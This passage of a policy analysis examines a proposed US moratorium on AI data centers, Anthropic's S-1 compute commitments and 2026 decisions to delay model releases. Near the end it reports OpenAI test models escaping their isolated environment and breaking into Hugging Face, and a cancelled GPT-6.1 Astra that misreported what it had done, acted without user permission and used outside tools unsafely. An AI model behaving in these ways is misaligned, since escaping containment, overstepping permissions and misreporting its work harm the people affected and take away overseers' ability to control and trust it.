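The approval condition is much stronger than the evaluation term in Biden's leases, which gave no agency the power to delay a release. It would also apply wherever a developer trained its model. But it covers only release, so a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it inside the company, where it might escape control or someone might steal it. The bill also leaves the tests, and the agency that would run them, to the later law.

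The Secretary of Energy would have to publish a quarterly report on every AI data center, and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The reports would cover eleven subjects, including financing, water, energy, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, but not which models a site trains or who rents its computers. A safety regulator would have to get that information elsewhere.

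Finally, the Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Since those laws include the conditions on jobs and wealth, hardly any country would qualify at first.

### Withholding construction to get a different law

New York is withholding permits that concern the same subjects as the rules it wants. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, by contrast, would halt construction to obtain rules about the release of AI models. Only Congress could lift the ban, so a developer couldn't get permission to build by testing its models carefully. The ban would therefore give individual developers no added reason to be careful, but it would give the industry a strong reason to lobby for a safety law.

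That incentive could be worth roughly $200 billion. Owners would lose about that much if all 38 GW that the industry expects to open in 2027 were a year late and each 100 MW lost the $543 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated. The true figure could be well below this, because some of those data centers wouldn't count as AI sites and the estimate comes from a model of one small site. It would still be far more than any fine in the earlier cases.

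But the industry has the same $200 billion reason to block the moratorium. And if Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could find enough votes for it, they could presumably use those votes to pass the safety law directly, without stopping construction.

One answer is that a halt is easier to agree on. Members of Congress who want lower electricity bills, more protection for workers or safer AI could all vote for it without settling how an agency should test a model. The other is that a moratorium changes what happens if Congress does nothing. Deadlock now lets developers build and release as they like, but under a moratorium it would leave the sites unfinished, and the companies would have to persuade Congress to act. Delay would then hurt the developers, whereas it hurt the neighbors in the dispute over xAI's turbines.

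This would only work if Congress kept the moratorium in place until its conditions were met. No Congress can bind a later one, so legislators could repeal it at any time before then. The owners, lenders and builders of nearly finished sites would press hardest for repeal or a quick exemption, because their idle chips would lose value every day. Yet stopping those sites gives the bill much of its force. New York's legislature avoided this problem by exempting projects under construction, but gave up most of its immediate leverage.

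### What would keep running

Existing data centers could keep operating under the moratorium. Developers could continue training models there, and could shift capacity from serving users to training. They would also keep finding better algorithms.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, and the lower estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year. Together they make effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms, grow fifteenfold a year. If the moratorium held training compute constant, effective compute would still triple each year, and an advance that now takes one year would take about two and a half. At MIRI's much higher estimate of sixtyfold algorithmic progress, an advance that now takes one year would take about seventeen months, so the moratorium would slow frontier AI much less. Both figures are imprecise. Developers would speed up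 again if they shifted chips from serving users to training, while a shortage of chips for experiments might slow their work on algorithms.

The bill doesn't define "upgrade," and its effect depends heavily on the definition. Owners regularly replace their chips with newer ones that do more work with the same electricity. If replacement counts as an upgrade, total computing capacity would stop growing and then shrink as old chips failed. If it doesn't, owners could keep adding computing power inside the same buildings, and the moratorium would mainly limit their electricity use.

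### Building abroad

Developers might respond to a national ban by building in other countries, so the bill's sponsors included an export ban. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), the export ban would "stop a global race" to eliminate jobs or build a destructive AI. An American company would certainly find it difficult to send its Nvidia chips to a new site in, for example, the Persian Gulf.

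The Sanders bill's export ban would not stop a country that can make its own chips. China already faces US limits on chip purchases, so the ban would change less there than among American allies, which could lose access to the best chips. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told Long and Webb that a blanket moratorium would "hand AI over to China". China's developers are some months behind the American leaders, and a long halt could let them catch up.

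How serious this is depends on why one worries about AI. If the main danger is that any developer could lose control of a very capable model, a slower American industry reduces the danger even if China gains ground, as long as China doesn't soon reach the same point with less care. But the moratorium could make things worse if the main danger is that an authoritarian government gets the most capable models first. The bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a slowdown, but both made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too. An export ban might encourage other governments to pass similar laws, but it can't force them to.

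### Who gains from scarcity

A halt to construction would make existing data centers more valuable, because demand for computing would keep growing while supply did not. By Cleanview's revenue estimate, even a 10 percent rise in rents from scarcity would bring the owner of a 1 GW site at least $1 billion more a year.

A construction ban could divide the industry. Companies with half-built sites would want Congress to lift the ban quickly and might support a safety law to end it. Companies with plenty of capacity could wait, since their rivals couldn't build any. Small developers that rent their compute would suffer most and have the least influence in Washington. The $200 billion figure overstates the pressure on Congress because gains to some companies would offset part of the losses to others.

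Scarcity could also affect safety inside the companies. Developers test models on the same chips they use to train and run them, so a higher price for computing makes testing more expensive. A law requiring a minimum amount of testing would counter this, but the moratorium would begin before such a law existed.

### Whether the coalition would accept lower bills

Most people who oppose a data center in their town want lower utility bills, clean air or quiet. The bill's sponsors hope to unite these opponents with people worried about AI. This makes the coalition bigger, but companies can satisfy most of its members without changing their models.

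In March 2026, technology companies signed pledges at the White House to buy, bring or build the power for their own data centers, so that other customers don't pay for it. In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson proposed cost and water rules and an end to a tax break, while campaigners asked for a three-year moratorium (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*). A similar bill there failed earlier in the year after Amazon and Microsoft lobbied against it. Ferguson's allies also want to ban nondisclosure agreements between developers and public agencies, which could help outsiders learn who is behind a site. None of these measures would require anyone to test an AI model.

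The bill lists all its conditions together so that a law on electricity prices alone would not lift the ban. This protects the safety condition only as long as Congress insists on the full list. It also keeps the ban in place after a strong safety law passes if Congress still disagrees about how to share AI's profits. Someone who cares only about dangerous models might consider that a serious drawback.

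The wording already differs between the Senate and House summaries. Sanders's summary says the required laws must protect "the future of humanity". *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, instead says "long-term economic and social stability". The difference may be only stylistic, since Ocasio-Cortez still speaks of "existential harm" in the same release, but this kind of change would make the bill easier to satisfy without a test for catastrophic risks.

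Sanders thinks public opinion is moving his way. He told Long and Webb in July that people increasingly want to slow AI down to understand its effects on the economy, privacy and children's mental health, "and existential threats as well". Bernard found that such concerns were almost absent from state data center bills, which suggests that state legislators have not yet followed.

### The debate over moratoria as a safety tactic

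*Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, by Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, emphasizes the need to hold companies accountable. New York's order illustrates their concern, since the state could keep its moratorium for years without learning anything about a model. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez could reply that theirs isn't meant as a substitute, because it would end only when federal oversight began. The Brookings objection applies to their bill mainly if Congress passes the halt but never agrees on the oversight that would end it.

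For people who worry mainly about catastrophic risks, the best argument for a construction ban is that outsiders can check it. The bill quotes a 2023 open letter whose signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months, by all developers, in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Checking that nobody is training a model requires access to the computers, but satellite images can show whether anyone is building. Barnett's warning that control over compute will weaken as algorithms improve is also a reason to act on large sites soon. A construction ban would also be a step toward the halt that MIRI wants.

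But neither the 2023 letter nor the later statement by Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton that the bill quotes asked for a halt to construction. Bengio and Hinton called for prohibiting superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a prohibition would forbid the dangerous activity directly, without restricting other data centers. A construction ban treats a data center used for medical software the same as one used for frontier training if both use enough power and liquid cooling.

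The ban also risks a jump in progress when it ends. Developers would have several years of better algorithms to apply, and might rush to build and train at once. This would matter less if an effective safety law ended the ban than if Congress simply gave up.

IFP's Special Compute Zones would instead let developers build faster if they met security requirements. A developer would gain by accepting these terms even if no other developer did, and the data centers would stay in the United States, where the government can inspect them. But a moratorium also puts pressure on developers that are willing to build without government help, because it leaves them no legal way to build.

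### Prospects after the midterms

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, which will make hearings easier to get. Frank Pallone, a moderate and then the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a federal moratorium during the summer. But in July, congressional Democrats as a whole did not yet support the idea, and Gottheimer's objection shows how the party could split over China. Most Republicans prefer the voluntary pledges on power costs, though Nancy Mace of South Carolina supported a pause in her state.

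The Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill. President Trump, who criticized New York's pause and has tried to speed up construction, could veto it, and an override would take two-thirds of both houses. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the news site Transformer (2026), judged that the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely, though that legislation would also need his signature. A separate law on testing models could also be vetoed, but it would not first have to halt $200 billion worth of construction.

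## What Anthropic and other developers have disclosed about their spending

Until October 2026, outsiders had to work out what Anthropic owed for compute from press reports and its suppliers' accounts. The company then prepared to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires filing a registration statement, usually an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, and amendments in November added figures that the first version had left blank. Readers can use these documents to estimate how long a frontier developer could keep paying its bills if it held back a model.

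### How much Anthropic owes, and when

On November 10, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion in all before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. If Anthropic pays evenly within each period, the yearly amounts are:

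| Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | about $30 billion |

The first year's payments come to about $194 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $67.8 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, it would fall $2.9 billion short of these obligations, before salaries. Six months of the obligations come to about $35 billion, compared with the $34 million that the developer in the earlier Ohio example still owed the electric utility for the six months its 1,000 MW site was shut.

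Anthropic's revenue, however, grew 47 percent from the second to the third quarter of 2026, and about twelvefold from a year earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $1.38 billion for the third quarter of 2025.

The payments are heaviest from late 2027 to 2030, and they may be larger than Anthropic's table of obligations shows. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the table omits a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips for 2028 to 2031. Including them would take the total past $1 trillion.

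### Which payments Anthropic could avoid

Some of the $900.9 billion is firmly take-or-pay, and Anthropic could escape other parts under certain conditions. The main terms, from the filings of late October and early November, are:

| Arrangement | Amount | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud, to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | None reported. Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
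| Amazon cloud, to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft cloud, to June 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for blocks of capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice by either side, after an initial period |
| Leases not yet started on June 30 | $321.4 billion | Varies by lease |

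These rows are not a complete list, and they don't add up to the total. The three cloud minimums come to $276.2 billion, about 31 percent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported on November 2. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion and get no computing for it. A short pause might cost less. If the minimum applies only to the contract as a whole, Anthropic could use less computing for six months and make up the difference later.

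*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the November 2 version, reports that $213.8 billion of the commitments are ones that either party may be able to end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier's financing, buildings or regulatory approvals. For example, $34.9 billion promised to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure its lease on the facility. But only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so about 94 percent of the first year's payments are firm. Many of the conditions depend on what a supplier manages to do, so Anthropic can't use them to cancel at will.

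None of the exits in the table mentions safety. A government order to withdraw one of Anthropic's models would not be a breach by Amazon, so the payments to Amazon would probably continue. Lawyers might argue that such an order excuses nonpayment, but a clause suspending payments during a safety review would be much more dependable.

Anthropic has postponed some of its costs in exchange for larger payments later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover rent for chips, with interest that compounds instead of being due in cash. At 9% interest, a debt of $42 billion would grow by about $3.8 billion in its first year.

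### The contract with SpaceX

The agreement with SpaceX, whose AI division is the former xAI, puts Anthropic under much less pressure than its size suggests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would originally pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026.

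Either side can still end the two SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, but only after their initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could therefore leave the first by early April and the second by the end of May. Once both initial periods have ended, it would be committed at any time to roughly three months' payments, or $9.3 billion, out of a contract value of up to $120.5 billion. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, more than its combined minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if those are spread evenly over their terms. Yet in a year-long safety pause, Anthropic would owe the three cloud companies far more than it owed SpaceX, because it could stop paying SpaceX after the first few months.

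Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments in the third quarter and said that this cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. The extra cost and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX reported almost exactly $5.0 billion of revenue from its largest customer that quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic.

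Either side can end the agreements, so SpaceX could also cut Anthropic off from an enormous amount of compute in about three months. No permit authority in the earlier cases could stop a developer's work so quickly and simply, and SpaceX is a competitor. SpaceX told the SEC that if the agreements ended, it could easily provide the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. An order that stopped Anthropic from using the chips would therefore leave them idle only briefly. SpaceX would lose little, and a different developer would probably train on them.

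### Whether Anthropic could afford to wait

On September 30, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion. Its initial public offering then raised more than it had expected. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, the company estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial offering in history. They closed the first day just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

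Existing shareholders were due to sell only about 3 percent of the shares in the offering, so nearly all the money went to Anthropic. That money and the company's cash and investments total about $213 billion, or three times the first year's obligations.

Anthropic also has other costs. It spent about $7.7 billion in the third quarter on things other than compute, including the non-cash donation charge. Without that charge, the rest comes to about $23 billion a year. If these costs stay level, Anthropic needs roughly $93 billion in the first year and $140 billion a year from October 2027. The $213 billion would then last as follows:

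| Revenue after September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Grows 13 percent each quarter | Revenue alone covers the first year |
| Stays at the third-quarter level | The money runs out in spring 2030 |
| Halves immediately | The money runs out in early 2029 |

The dates are approximate because the calculation leaves out cancellations, new loans and further share sales, which would give Anthropic more time, as well as new contracts and the likely growth of other costs, which would give it less. Still, the margin is wide enough that Anthropic could hold back a new model for six months, see no growth and pay every bill. The risk of default, which could tempt a company to release an unsafe model, is low for now.

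It would rise if growth stayed weak for several years. Revenue has to double from its third-quarter level to cover $140 billion a year. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It also said it expects its growth rate to decline.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, enough to cover 56 days of the first year's obligations. Anthropic is trying to sign more customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

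Customers might leave if a safety delay let a rival's model pull ahead. Anthropic's third quarter offers some evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's models compared poorly with its competitors' that quarter. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion the quarter before. Being a few months behind seems to have slowed growth without reversing it. One quarter in a booming market can't show what a longer delay would do, and customers may be less patient once there is enough compute for everyone.

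### Planning for low growth

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the risk developers take by arranging compute years before they know what their revenue will be. A developer that buys too little loses customers to competitors, and one that buys too much may be unable to pay for it. Amodei said Anthropic planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, meaning that it expected to do better about nine times out of ten.

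A company that really does this will usually have spare money, which it could spend on a delay. But Amodei spoke before Anthropic signed most of the contracts in the table. It agreed to the Google deal in March 2026, the Amazon deal in April and the SpaceX deal from May onward, and later enlarged some of them. The S-1 lists the commitments, but outsiders can't use the reported figures to check what growth the company now considers a 10th-percentile result. The spare money is also meant to cover weak demand, so it would have to cover both problems if a safety problem and a fall in demand came together, perhaps because the safety problem had frightened customers.

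Anthropic's suppliers might help it through a bad year by accepting later payments. Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company, so driving it into bankruptcy over missed payments would damage their own investments. They would also lose a very large customer, since Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up about 19 percent of the $578 billion in orders that Amazon's cloud business reported on September 30.

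But the same investors can also press for growth. According to Rijo's account of the exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Holding back a model could therefore cost Anthropic both the sales and part of the investment that might have replaced them.

New shareholders in Anthropic have less power to object than shareholders in most companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose (the responsible development of advanced AI) and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't replace the board for delaying a model. They could sell their shares, and if that lowered the price,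 Anthropic would find it harder to raise money and to keep employees who own shares.

### What Anthropic would be pausing

The cost of a pause depends partly on whether the company stops training, delays a release or withdraws a model already in use. Most AI compute goes to inference, but Anthropic seems to spend more on research and future models. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and that compute for research and future models cost $9.7 billion. The second figure probably includes the first. If the two were separate, subtracting the second quarter's compute bill from their sum would leave more than Anthropic's entire expenses for the first quarter. In either case, no more than about a quarter of the compute spending went to serving customers.

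If an authority stopped Anthropic from training but let it keep selling, the company could use many of its training chips to serve paying customers. It was short of capacity in the third quarter and paid extra for compute at short notice, so halting training might save it money for a few months. The losses would come later, when rivals had newer models to sell.

An order to withdraw a model that customers already use would immediately reduce the developer's revenue, while its infrastructure payments continued. Review therefore makes more financial sense before or during training, when control over large sites is also most useful.

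### Developers with other sources of money

Other companies' latest figures show how differently they pay for compute.

| Company | Latest figures | Other sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025: revenue of $13.1 billion, operating loss of $20.9 billion | Investors |
| SpaceX | Third quarter of 2026: revenue of $14.6 billion, over a third of it from one customer | Rockets, satellite internet, investors |
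| Amazon | September 30, 2026: $578 billion in cloud orders, $165 billion in leases not yet started | Shopping, advertising, cloud |
| Microsoft | Latest quarter: capital expenditure below $50 billion | Software, cloud |

According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's numbers come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025, and nearly half of its total costs were payments to Microsoft. The figures are a year old, but a developer with losses like these depends on investors to keep funding it and could withstand a delay much less easily than Anthropic can now.

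OpenAI and Anthropic have reported far larger net losses, $60.4 billion for OpenAI in 2025 and $80.7 billion for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. These losses are a poor measure of the companies' ability to pay. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's loss arose because its rising value forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors, which used no cash.

Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. Together with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, they have paid for data centers largely from the profits of their existing businesses. Suppose Google and a smaller developer each use a 1 GW site and each hold back a model for six months. If Google owns its site, it has already paid for the chips. At the $16 million a day in the earlier example, the chips lose perhaps $3 billion of value in that time, but Google doesn't have to pay that amount in cash, and it can use the chips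 for search or rent them to someone else. The smaller developer rents its site. At the $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year that Cleanview estimates, it owes its landlord $5 billion to $6 billion in cash for the six months. If it planned to pay the rent with revenue from the new model, it has to find the money elsewhere.

Renting can create less pressure than owning. A developer that rents on 90 days' notice can leave, while one that borrowed to build its own site still has to repay the loan. The difference in pressure depends on whether the payments are fixed and whether the company has other income. That difference is also shrinking if the big companies' capital expenditure is outgrowing their cash flow, as Epoch AI projected.

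A rich company has more money to spend on precautions, but it can also withstand the consequences of carelessness more easily. It can pay fines, wait out a lawsuit and continue a project for years after investors in a smaller company would have given up. However, a government can also put pressure on it by threatening its other business, such as contracts for software or cloud services.

Some of the pressure moves from the developer to its landlords. For example, TeraWulf has leased about 401 MW in Hawesville, Kentucky, to Anthropic for 20 years. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, points out that companies like this can borrow and build because a tenant has promised to pay. If Anthropic stopped paying during a safety pause, a small landlord could default before Anthropic was in any trouble. Elon Musk wrote in October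 that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. If he is even partly right, these landlords have few reserves, and they and their lenders would lobby hard against a pause.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes SpaceX's first profit as a public company to its AI business, which earns money by renting compute to other developers. SpaceX can therefore make money from a competitor's models as well as from its own model, Grok.

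### What securities law makes companies reveal

Anthropic disclosed all this because the law protects people who buy shares. Buyers can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one that the law requires. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can be liable even for an innocent mistake, and deliberate lies can lead to prison. SEC staff read the registration statement before the sale and can ask for changes.

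AI developers face few other disclosure duties this strong. The filings can also help safety oversight by revealing who rents a site, which satellite images can't show. TeraWulf's filing gave the tenant's name and the site's location, capacity and delivery dates (2027 and 2028). Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings that mentioned Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had published its own. Most came from investment funds that held Anthropic shares, but suppliers' filings already revealed several of the large contracts.

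Companies have a good deal of freedom over whom they name in their filings. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for chips that Anthropic leases. It named Anthropic in its press release but described the beneficiary in its filing only as "a customer". CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced a contract with Anthropic reportedly worth $6.8 billion but did not mention Anthropic in its 2026 filings with the SEC.

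The SpaceX contract shows how such a gap can arise. On May 29, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic as exhibits to its own prospectus. SpaceX answered that it didn't have to, because the agreements were ordinary business and it did not substantially depend on them. One reason it gave was the 90-day exit clause, which also makes a safety pause cheaper. After that prospectus, SpaceX did not name Anthropic in any filing, even as one unnamed customer grew to 34.5 percent of its revenue. The public learned the new terms in October from Anthropic's S-1.

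Investors and safety regulators also want different information. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who had violated its usage policy. An investor mainly needs to know the amount, because Anthropic may lose that revenue if it enforces its rules. A safety regulator would ask which rules the customers broke and what they used the models for. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic also warned investors that it might soon reach a threshold in its safety policy. The warning describes the policy's risk to the business but not how dangerous the next model is.

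A danger that would fall mostly on outsiders may not be material to investors. Companies also write prospectuses to sell shares, and Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The SEC would not correct that emphasis unless it misled investors. The cover of the prospectus states that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The agency can punish a company for hiding a dangerous model from investors, but it can't stop the company from releasing one after disclosing the risk.

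Penalties for concealment don't always work either. SCANA had public shareholders and was subject to the same laws, but its executives hid the problems at the V.C. Summer reactors. A developer that never sells shares to the public can avoid most of these duties, which is why readers learned about OpenAI's accounts from a journalist.

A safety law could copy the useful parts of investor disclosure rules, such as liability for omissions and staff who ask follow-up questions, but require companies to disclose what matters to anyone the model could harm rather than what matters to an investor. It could also require reports at fixed points in a model's development, so that disclosure doesn't depend on when a company needs money.

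### Developers that hold no permits

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own most of the buildings it uses and apply for the permits. A safety condition in one of those permits would apply to Anthropic only if the owner passed it on, and Anthropic could move its most sensitive work to another landlord's building.

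The contracts also protect Anthropic from some permit problems. Part of the $213.8 billion depends on suppliers getting regulatory approvals. If one of these suppliers is refused a permit, Anthropic may lose the capacity but owe nothing for it, while the supplier has an unfinished site. Permit problems therefore hurt the supplier first, and hurt the developer only when compute is so scarce that a lost site is hard to replace, as it was in the third quarter.

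Some sites serve more than one developer. SpaceX said in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting part of its capacity there and at Colossus 1 to Anthropic. If an authority shut Colossus II because of a dangerous version of Grok, it would also interrupt Anthropic's work. To stop only an Anthropic model, the authority would have to order Anthropic directly, because closing the site would also interrupt SpaceX's training.

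Legislators can avoid these problems by placing the duty on whoever trains the model, wherever they rent, as New York's RAISE Act does. They could also require every large landlord to identify its frontier customers and pass the same safety terms on to them, so that developers would gain nothing by moving. Either approach needs a state or national law, because no county deals with more than a few of Anthropic's landlords.

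Anthropic may soon hold some permits itself. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers, according to its S-1. A local authority could then negotiate directly with the company that trains the models, though it would still need a legal right to ask about them. Anthropic would also be committing its own capital to a site it couldn't leave on 90 days' notice.

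## Release decisions in 2026: did spending commitments prevent delay?

A developer that owes more than $70 billion within a year has a strong reason to start selling new models quickly. If such obligations override safety, developers will delay models less often or for less time as their obligations grow, and those with the least spare cash will delay least. Developers will also loosen safety promises that become expensive to keep. The decisions of 2026 mostly contradict the predictions about delay, but they fit the prediction about promises better.

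### Models that Anthropic and OpenAI held back

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to invited organizations. In June, Amodei called the model a sign that frontier AI posed a real threat to cybersecurity, including that of banks and critical infrastructure. By then, about 200 organizations in more than fifteen countries had access, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026). On June 9, the company released Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class open to everyone, with filters that send risky requests about biology and hacking to an older, weaker model.

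The public therefore waited about two months. During that time, Anthropic agreed to its very large contracts with Amazon and SpaceX but still did not open Mythos Preview to everyone. The restriction may have cost it little, however. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that exclusive access became part of the product's appeal, and investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May.

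Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was more expensive. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of its 2026 revenue were at risk. Anthropic gave up this revenue to limit how a customer could use its models, rather than to delay a release.

OpenAI's delays began after an accident. In July it disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Several decisions followed:

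| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Summer | Stops some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| August 7 | Slows the release of GPT-6 Astra |
| August 18 | Says its largest planned training run of this kind is still on hold |
| September 3 | Releases GPT-6 Astra, first to selected organizations |
| September 28 | Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
| November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

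The two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, described it as a pause in much of OpenAI's model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that securing the company's research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

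Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI later decided that Astra had reached that level but released it with added protections, limiting its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) shows that the release came 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

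The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

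OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 even though it had already paid to train it, although some of the work may have gone into the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers didn't wait long for that replacement. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, and Epoch AI was already comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with its rivals on November 17.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused work and Anthropic did not, although their finances should have made OpenAI the less cautious of the two. OpenAI had lost heavily in 2025, while Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had said days earlier that the safeguards in its 186-page risk report made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

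OpenAI had just had the more serious accident, which probably explains its pause better than its finances do. It also needed to keep its staff. Several safety leaders had already left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. A developer needs its researchers as much as its lenders, and in this case the researchers' influence favored delay.

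### The promise to pause that Anthropic removed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, in September 2023. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones. In response, SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and to 1.7 a year later.

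Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Anthropic would now pause only if its leaders decided both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the danger was material. If they judged the danger material but thought a competitor was ahead, the company could continue. In the new version, Anthropic also set nonbinding safety goals and promised regular risk reports, some with outside review.

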